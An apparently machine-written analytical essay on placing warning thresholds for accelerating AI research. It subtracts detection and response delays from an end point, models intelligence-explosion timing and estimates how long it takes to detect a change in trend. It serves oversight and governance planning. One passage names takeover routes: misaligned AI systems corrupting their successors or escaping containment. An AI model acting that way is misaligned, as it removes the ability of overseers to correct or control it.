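# Placing warning thresholds for AI acceleration by subtracting detection and response delays

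## What an acceleration warning threshold is and why it is placed by counting backward

An acceleration warning threshold is a measurable level of AI research automation, or rate of AI progress, that a company or government chooses in advance as the signal to start a response. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems, which could make AI progress speed up sharply, perhaps faster than companies and governments can react. The signal is useful only if it leaves enough time to measure the crossing, report it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. To allow for that time, the company or government counts backward from the date by which the response must already work, subtracts the time each step takes, and sets the threshold low enough to be crossed by the resulting date.

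### Automation, the feedback loop and acceleration

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing the next experiment. Most of the evidence on how far it has gone comes from the developers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose 22 authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites two series from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The second series matters more here because people may still have planned and checked all the code counted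 in the first. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a research automation milestone at OpenAI in September, with AI agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across the research teams.

AI can automate much of a research process without speeding it up much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of the company's research while humans remained involved, and that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". These findings are consistent, since a project that spends half its time on coding and half waiting for experiments can at most double in speed, even if coding takes no time.

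A feedback loop could turn automation into acceleration. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The loop can run through software alone, because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A self-reinforcing speed-up on a roughly fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

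Several frictions slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more, however capable its planners are. Whether the loop speeds up or fades after full automation depends largely on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above or below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. They judge that productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though gains from the newest systems are probably getting close.

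Acceleration means that the pace of AI progress is itself increasing, so doubling times get shorter. If a measure of AI capability doubles every six months, year after year, it grows fourfold a year, but planners can rely on that pace because the measure always grows by half a doubling during a three-month delay in responding. The acceleration multiple, m, is the current pace of progress divided by a stated baseline pace. With six-month doublings as the baseline, the measure doubles every six weeks at m = 4, and it doubles twice during the same delay. Some measures already show doubling times getting shorter. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. But task length measures what models can do, and a faster rise in it need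 not mean that research as a whole has sped up by the same factor.

### What a warning threshold does, and who sets one

The people who set a warning threshold expect it to be crossed, and they fail if nobody notices the crossing or no response is ready. The threshold therefore belongs well short of the limit, which sits at the edge of what is tolerable and should never be crossed. The margin between the two depends on how slowly people respond.

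For now, the working definitions of dangerous acceleration come from AI developers, who set most existing thresholds in published safety frameworks that tie capability levels to safeguards. Governments could write thresholds into law, but Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not name the indicators that companies must report. They propose standardised reporting of figures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, but leave the level of any legal threshold open. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice, but it kept its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

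Outside evaluators can measure whether a model has crossed a line if the company gives them access, but they have had little part in evaluating research automation. The forum critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in GPT-5.5's system card, the safety report released with the model. Biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. The critique proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the line, because a developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

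### The subtraction rule

Four delays separate the crossing of a threshold from a working response. The evaluation delay runs from the actual crossing until someone has measured it with enough confidence. The reporting delay runs from that measurement until the people who must decide have it. Deliberation time runs from their receipt of the report to a decision, and implementation time from the decision until the measure has its effect. Together, less any overlap between them, they make up the total lag, L. The end point, T, is the moment from which one counts back, by which the response must already be working. The rule is then:

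latest useful crossing date = end point − implementation time − deliberation time − reporting delay − evaluation delay

or, with C for the latest useful crossing date, C = T − L.

If the end point is 12 months away and the response takes 3 months to implement, the decision must come by month 9. Deliberation takes 2 months, so the report must arrive by month 7. Reporting takes 1 month, so the evaluation must be complete by month 6. The evaluation takes 2 months, so the warning threshold must be crossed by month 4. The total lag is 8 months, and 12 − 8 = 4.

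Now suppose someone had chosen the threshold by feel, at a level that AI research reaches in month 7, five months before the response must be in effect. Even if everyone works on schedule, the measurement arrives in month 9, the report in month 10 and the decision in month 12, and the response takes effect in month 15, three months too late.

The subtraction gives a date, but a threshold is a level on some measure, such as m = 1.5 or AI systems producing half of all research contributions. Converting the date to a level requires a model of how automation and pace rise on the way to the end point. If the date is month 4 and the model puts m at 1.5 in that month, then 1.5 is the highest threshold that still leaves time for the response.

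Engineers who design alarms for chemical plants and refineries also count backward. They choose the setpoint, the reading at which the alarm sounds, so that the operator and the equipment have time to act before the hazard arrives. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 400 centimetres and fills at 2 centimetres a minute. The operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, and the inlet valve needs another 5 to close. The level rises 30 centimetres in that time, so the setpoint can be no higher than 370 centimetres, and a careful engineer would put it lower. The main difference from AI is that the engineer usually knows the fill rate, or can work out the maximum from the size of the pump, while nobody knows the corresponding rate for AI research. Acceleration also means that this rate increases as the level rises.

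### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical is fully automated AI research, which either of two indicators can establish. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

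OpenAI's reason for having the High level is close to counting backward. The company says that large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it needs to have made significant progress on them by High. It does not specify the gap in months. The lagging indicator is also a poor warning because it requires m = 5 over a sustained period. If "several months" means three, the company would have gone through fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the test was met. Early warning therefore depends on the leading indicator, but the forum critique objects that OpenAI has given no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show.

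These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, and may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, though OpenAI kept using the level names through the autumn. In July, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally, according to the company's assessment, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In practice, even the Critical level sets conditions for going ahead, at least in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, from September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time in any category and strengthened the safeguards for its release.

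Two of Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" concern machine-learning research in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. Google does not quantify "substantially", whereas OpenAI uses a factor of five and Anthropic a factor of two. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends tighter security at each level. It also requires adequate safeguards before external release and before high-risk internal use, which includes automating machine-learning research, but not before further development.

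The nearest counterpart to the engineer's setpoint is Google's "alert threshold", which the company sets "marginally earlier" than each critical level. The idea goes back to the first version of the framework, in which Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running its early-warning evaluations "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. Google also allows for acceleration, since it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests the safety buffer has become too thin.

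The buffer looks too small. Google says it is mainly for the chance that a model reaches a critical level before the next round of assessment, which is part of the evaluation delay. Google mentions no allowance for the other three delays. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level, because it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is a fair point about safeguards, but waiting can leave much of the deliberation and all of the implementation until after the model has reached the level, which the alert was meant to anticipate.

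## Choosing the end point and modelling the time before it

The subtraction rule requires an event to count back from and an estimate of how far away that event is. Forecasters disagree about both, and they disagree about dates partly because they have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by an AI timeline, ranging from the first system with a particular ability to the death of every human. Four events are serious candidates for the end point of a warning threshold: full automation of AI research, the start of self-sustaining acceleration, a tenfold pace of progress, and the last moment at which an outside party can still change the course.

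### Four candidate end points

Full automation is the usual end point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By its definition, a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead require AI systems to be able to match or exceed human researchers' improvements at equal cost, whether or not the company keeps its human researchers.

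This milestone is practical because developers already test for versions of it, but it comes at the start of a possible runaway and does not settle whether one follows. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that progress can still fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some other input runs short.

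Chan and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Once AI does all the research, the condition for this is r > 1, which they treat as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. That condition makes a poor deadline, though, because nobody can measure r directly and acceleration may start so slowly that the pace takes years to double.

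A tenfold pace means that a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. The number is arbitrary, but it makes the effect of a delay easy to see, since a one-month reporting delay lets through ten months of progress at today's rate. The end point must also specify what is moving ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other work, so software might advance quickly while the economy barely changes. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure effects in the physical world, for instance how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in a calendar year. This measure is a better guide to consequences, but it comes late as the end point for a warning because the AI systems that produce those effects must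 exist first.

In principle, the end point should be the last moment at which an outside party can still change the course of events, because a response that takes effect later achieves nothing. Mowshowitz calls this the point of no return, after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out". He expects humans to lose control gradually but still finds it useful to speak of a point.

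The end point depends on how the ability to intervene is lost. Chan and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. People who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to find faults in it. Misaligned AI systems may corrupt their successors or escape containment. A company or state may gain such a lead that courts and rivals no longer restrain it. Any of these could happen well before research reaches a tenfold pace. Lifland and colleagues add that, as soon as research is fully automated, China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights. A pause at the original developer would then no longer stop the work.

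Modellers use the other three events because they can calculate them. A growth equation has variables for software quality and research labour but not for a regulator's legal powers, the security of model weights or the aims of an AI system, and no past case supplies the data. It is sensible to count back from a modelled event and say whether it probably falls before or after the real deadline. Full automation probably falls before it, and a tenfold pace may well fall after it. In the model that follows, these two events are 17 months apart, while going from a tenfold to a twentyfold pace adds only one month. The choice between full automation and some very fast pace therefore affects the calculation much more than the exact multiple does.

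### From a growth equation to a date

Chan and colleagues set out their model in the supplement to their paper. It begins with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, allowing for duplicated effort. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Chan and colleagues leave out limits from compute and data.

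As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it depends on A. Suppose all improvements in software let the same chips run more AI researchers. Doubling A then doubles E. Suppose instead that improvements produce more capable AI researchers and no more of them. Chan and colleagues then assume that effective labour still rises in proportion to A, and they admit that this is questionable. Either way E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

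dA/dt = cA^(1+d), where d = λ − β and c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^d. If d is positive, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If d is zero, growth stays exponential, and if d is negative, growth slows. Since r = λ/β, d is positive exactly when r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the exponents from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average their central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so d = 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The following doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings, or a 370-fold improvement in A. For simplicity,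 Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

An exact formula is easy to derive and more useful than a list of doublings. Separating the variables and integrating from the start, when A = A₀, gives:

A₀^(−d) − A^(−d) = c × d × t

The acceleration multiple m is the growth rate at time t divided by the growth rate at the start, which is (A/A₀)^d. Dividing both sides by A₀^(−d) turns the left-hand side into 1 − 1/m, and so:

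t(m) = T(1 − 1/m)

The constant T combines c, d and A₀, and the first doubling determines its value. At 4.5 months m has reached 2^d, so T = 4.5/(1 − 2^(−d)), or about 19 months.

In this formula, the end point T of the subtraction rule is the month in which the calculated pace becomes infinite, which is the latest end point the equation allows. Real research will never reach an infinite pace because, as Chan and colleagues observe, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The formula gives a pace of 2 after 9.5 months, 5 after 15.2 months and 10 after 17.1 months, so the pace has only doubled when half of the time before T has gone. A planner can read the level of a threshold off the same curve.

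Chan and colleagues also measure time from full automation but assume that software progress is still at today's pace then, as if AI had not already sped up research. If progress is already twice as fast when AI takes over the last human task, the time left before a tenfold pace is T(1/2 − 1/10), which is 7.6 months. Some speedup before full automation looks likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's capability progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range around that figure, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

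### How much depends on r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals are far wider, running from 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. The table shows how the window changes across those values of r, with β held at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | d | T (months) | Tenfold pace after (months) |
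|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | −0.63 | none | never; the second doubling takes 6.9 months |
| 0.73 | −0.27 | none | never; the second doubling takes 5.4 months |
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 94 | 85 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 34 | 31 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 19 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| 2.09 | 1.10 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 2.71 | 1.73 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3.21 | 2.23 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which there is no runaway. For values above 1, the time to reach a tenfold pace ranges from five months to seven years, so a single estimate of 17 months conveys very little of the uncertainty.

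Even r does not determine the window on its own, because T depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is their ratio. If r is 2.09 because ideas get harder to find more slowly than Ho and Whitfill estimated, and λ is still 1.40, then d is 0.73 and the tenfold pace comes after about 10 months instead of 7.6.

However large r becomes, T also cannot fall below the 4.5 months of the first doubling, so any shorter window requires a faster start. T is proportional to the length of that first doubling, estimates of which also vary. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5 times, for small-scale training, to 10 times. The lowest figure for training at frontier scale is 2.5 times. Gains of 2.5 and 10 times a year correspond to doublings every 9.1 and 3.6 months. With d at 0.39, progress would reach the tenfold pace after 34 and 14 months, respectively.

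Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. On a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower. The estimates could be too low because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Most also treat capability as if it were headcount, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction. Economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few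 per cent a year, which is much slower than doubling every few months.

I would add weight to the first of these doubts, because the calculation is about a fixed stock of chips.

If compute growth accounts for as little as 30% of λ, holding the chips fixed reduces λ to 0.98. That puts r below 1, so there is no runaway.

### Other published windows

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a much shorter window than 17 months. If a software intelligence explosion occurs, the first systems that fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones "within months", even with fixed computing power. The analysis starts from a slower pace, with efficiency doubling about every six months, but the window is shorter because the much larger AI workforce sharply raises that pace at the start, before any feedback sets in. Chan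 and colleagues leave this initial jump out of their arithmetic.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates back and forth. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI went from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, over the course of 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year window would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After METR's assessment, the group moved its dates forward again in November.

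For that latest update, Lifland and colleagues used the same model but kept only the simulated paths in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is how they interpreted METR's result. In the remaining paths, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Considering all these results, the forecasters expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

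The filtering has a weakness, because less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. The surviving paths are therefore a small and unusual part of a model that had just been badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her November extrapolation starts from the same doubling of capability progress, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses that doubling to estimate how much AI has increased research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute normally supplies between a third and a half of progress, and its growth has not sped up, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Improving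 algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate of the present uplift to about 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

She concludes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The squaring also magnifies any error in METR's figure. Before the allowance for harder ideas, the same steps give a labour uplift of 2.1 to 2.6 times for a speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of the range, and 16 to 25 times for a speed-up of 3.

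Cunningham and colleagues test whether a runaway has begun, but give no date for one. They multiply three responses: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when software improves. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and find that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to do this. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). The paper predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the 9% figure has been rising.

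The estimate still helps with interpreting a doubled pace of progress. Nine is 60% of fifteen, so each 1% of progress that comes from outside inputs yields a further 0.6% through the loop, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A loop well short of a runaway could thus raise progress to two and a half times the pace that outside inputs would support alone, and then hold it there. A doubled pace is therefore consistent with both the early stage of an intelligence explosion and no explosion at all.

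### What could slow the acceleration

A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent runaway acceleration on existing chips. Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) found a software intelligence explosion to be impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they already extrapolate from very small scales and could get better at it.

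If labour and compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, and both grew at similar rates in the historical data, labour alone accounts for half of λ. With the chips fixed, r would then be about 0.7, and progress would slow after full automation. This doesn't affect her extrapolation, because she does not hold compute fixed, but her arithmetic for labour is inconsistent with the 17-month window.

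METR's result is evidence against the most extreme view of compute, that extra labour hardly helps, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while training compute did not grow any faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts this but finds a milder view more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", though he now thinks it more likely than before. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

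The time that each round of research takes could impose a similar cap. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, divides an explosion into phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the time between rounds shrinks towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can get no shorter, the growth rate stops rising, and later the software approaches its own limits. Equations like the one above could fit the middle phase well but fail after it. Suppose each round doubles A and no round can take less than a month. In the series of doublings that begins with 4.5 months, the seventh would start after about 15 months and take less than a month. With the limit, A would instead double once a month from then on and never reach the tenfold pace.

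Training runs are the obvious candidate for such a limit, since they can take three months or more. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the last four of the nine doublings together take little more than three months, so all four would have to happen within about one such run. Developers can work around this by continuing to improve a model after its initial training and by using more efficient training to reach a given capability sooner. It is unclear how far these methods can go, and this uncertainty affects the end of the window much more than the beginning.

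Hard-to-automate tasks could delay the whole sequence. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research judgement into two skills. One is predicting which small-scale results will hold up at full scale, which AI can learn from rapid feedback. The other is judging whether a measured gain has real value, which is hard to check. In the baseline, the second skill improves at a sixth of the speed of the first, and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve equally fast, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. There is little evidence to determine their relative speeds.

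Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven automation can also end an acceleration that has already begun. If AI speeds up one part of model training but not another, the slower part comes to dominate the total cost, and progress stalls after a "growth spurt". Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. But Chan and colleagues cite a result from Davidson and others that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation.

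These frictions justify a longer median. They do much less to lengthen the fastest cases, in which, by definition, few of them bind.

### Stating a window

A forecast can be used for counting back when it defines both ends of the window and gives more than one possible length. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to build scenarios from forecasts instead of optimising around a point estimate, and to pose forecasts as conditional questions. For a warning threshold, this means using both a median and a fast tail, such as the fastest 5% of modelled cases. How much weight to give the fast tail depends on how harmful a late response and a false alarm would each be.

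Naming both ends of the window guards against the common mistake of subtracting one median date from another. In the filtered model of Lifland and colleagues, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, and ronbodkin gives their median for AI that outperforms top experts as July 2027. The five months between these dates are not the median length of the window. The two dates may rest on different conditions, and a simulated path that reaches the AI researcher early does not necessarily reach AI that outperforms top experts soon afterwards. The length of the window has to be calculated separately for each simulated path.

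The forecaster must also say whether the figures are conditional on a runaway. If we treat Ho and Whitfill's interval for r, 0.73 to 2.09, as a bell curve, about 84% of cases have r above 1 and so run away. Across all cases, the median wait for a tenfold pace is about 16 months, and the fastest 5% take 7.6 months or less. Among the runaways alone, the median is about 14 months, and the fastest 5% take 7.4 months or less.

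The gap between figures for all cases and figures for runaways only widens when runaways are rarer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after AI reaches a high human level. The survey question was slightly different and the answers are several years old, but if the chance of a runaway is 20%, the tenfold pace never comes in four cases out of five, so there is no median window across all cases. The fastest 5% of all cases are then the fastest quarter of the runaways, a much less extreme group than the fastest 5% of runaways. Two forecasters with the same model could therefore report very different fast tails, and readers could tell why only if the forecasters stated whether they had counted all cases or only runaways.

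The subtraction should use the window conditional on a runaway, because the threshold has to leave enough time in the cases where the response is needed. The chance of a runaway should be given beside it. Cases where the acceleration fades matter when deciding how costly a response to prepare, but averaging them into the window makes it look longer than it would be in an emergency.

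## Estimating the evaluation delay

The evaluation delay is the first of the four delays in the total lag. It is the time evaluators spend waiting for the next measurement, running the test and interpreting the result. If the threshold is a rate of progress, they must also collect enough scores to distinguish a change in trend from noise, which is usually the longest step.

The wait for a measurement varies. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a scale of general capability. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The records came 1.7 months apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 days to nearly three and a half months.

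Interpretation can take just as long. Anthropic issued a risk report in February 2026 that covered the automation of research, and METR published its review of that part in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions more than two dozen questions that Anthropic answered during the review. A developer that tests its own models avoids most of this wait, but its assessment is not independent.

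### How many months of scores a change of trend needs

Suppose an index has been rising along a straight line whose slope evaluators know well, and the slope then increases by b points a month. A new score arrives every k months, and each differs from the line by an independent random error with standard deviation s. After t months there are n = t/k new scores. Evaluators fit a line to only these scores and check whether its slope exceeds the old one by two standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

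The standard error of a fitted slope is s/√S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the measurement dates from their average. For n evenly spaced dates S equals k²n(n² − 1)/12, which is close to k²n³/12, or t³/(12k). So:

standard error ≈ s × √(12k) / t^(3/2)

Setting b equal to two standard errors and solving for t gives:

t ≈ (2s × √(12k) / b)^(2/3)

Suppose s = 2 points, b = 1.25 points a month, and evaluators get one score a month. If the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, the acceleration multiple m has gone from 1 to 2, and detecting the change takes about 5 months. With a score every two months, the formula gives about 6 months, but three scores are not quite enough, so evaluators have to wait for the fourth, in month 8. Smaller accelerations take longer to detect, about 8 months for m = 1.5 and 11 for m = 1.3 with monthly scores.

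Epoch's data give similar results. Its record-setting models scatter around their trend by about 1.2 points, and the trend rises 14 points a year. With a new record every 1.7 months, the formula implies that a doubled pace would become detectable after about 4.4 months. In practice, that means waiting for the third new record, in month 5.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, the estimated slope is as likely to fall below its true value as above it, so there is an even chance of a signal by month 5. For a 90% chance, evaluators need about 7 months. Second, the signal shows that the pace has increased, but not precisely by how much. In month 5 the two-standard-error range for m runs from 1 to 3, and narrowing it to between 1.5 and 2.5 takes about 8 months.

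A real acceleration would probably be gradual. On the 17-month curve from the previous section, the pace reaches 2 in month 9.5 and keeps rising. If the index gains a fixed number of points for each doubling of software quality, scores from then on give a signal after about 3.7 months, sooner than if the new slope were constant. By then the pace has reached 3.3. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 makes the crossing 3.2 months earlier but the signal only about 1.7 months earlier, because the smaller change is harder to detect.

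### What shortens the wait

More frequent scores shorten the wait only modestly, because t depends on the cube root of k. Four scores a month instead of one would reduce the wait from 5 months to about 3, and only if each score carries new information. Scoring the same model four times does not provide four independent readings of the trend. Halving the noise shortens the wait as much as quadrupling the number of scores.

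Developers can also score models when training ends instead of waiting for release. The timing matters when progress is fast. According to Globaia, METR's November estimate of Anthropic's trend was higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

Evaluators can shorten the wait without collecting extra data if they assume that the two trends join at the break. They then only need to estimate how quickly scores diverge from the old trend. If they also know the date of the break, the 12 in the formula becomes a 3, which halves the standard error and reduces the wait from 5 months to about 3. But the assumption may not hold, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a steeper slope. Evaluators who assumed that the trends joined would count some of that jump as part of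 the steeper slope.

### How long the 2024 speed-up took to recognise

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The data used to find the break ended 20 months after it.

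The formula accounts for about 12 of those months, given a new record every three months and s = 2. The rest may come from the extra uncertainty of estimating the old slope and the break date from the same data, or from when the researchers chose to look. Even with 20 months of later scores, the 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so an evaluator with a threshold of 1.5 could not have been confident that progress had crossed it.

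Epoch returned to the question in April 2026 with four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, and compared how well each predicted the following six months. Three measures showed a speed-up. Separate lines for reasoning and other models fitted these three best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Two years after the break, Epoch still could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but it had only a year of scores from before reasoning models, so one would have been hard to detect.

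### Why two indices disagreed in 2026

Epoch's data to mid-August 2026 show no further speed-up. The record score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, and the best score, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was slightly below the 164.5 predicted by that line. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd interprets that version as showing that Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months when it appeared in April.

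Todd's best guess is that the two indexes test different tasks. Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own, while mathematics mainly determines scores at the top of Epoch's. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because coding matters more to a feedback loop in AI research. That seems right for a warning threshold, provided outsiders can check Anthropic's internal tests.

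The indices also differ in that Epoch's line tracks the best model from any company, while Anthropic's tracks only its own models. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. Epoch's scores support this. Anthropic's best model went from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of 23 points a year, while the industry record stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. One company's progress can therefore speed up sharply without changing the industry trend. A threshold for acceleration inside a company needs that company's scores and some way to distinguish catching up from acceleration caused by automation.

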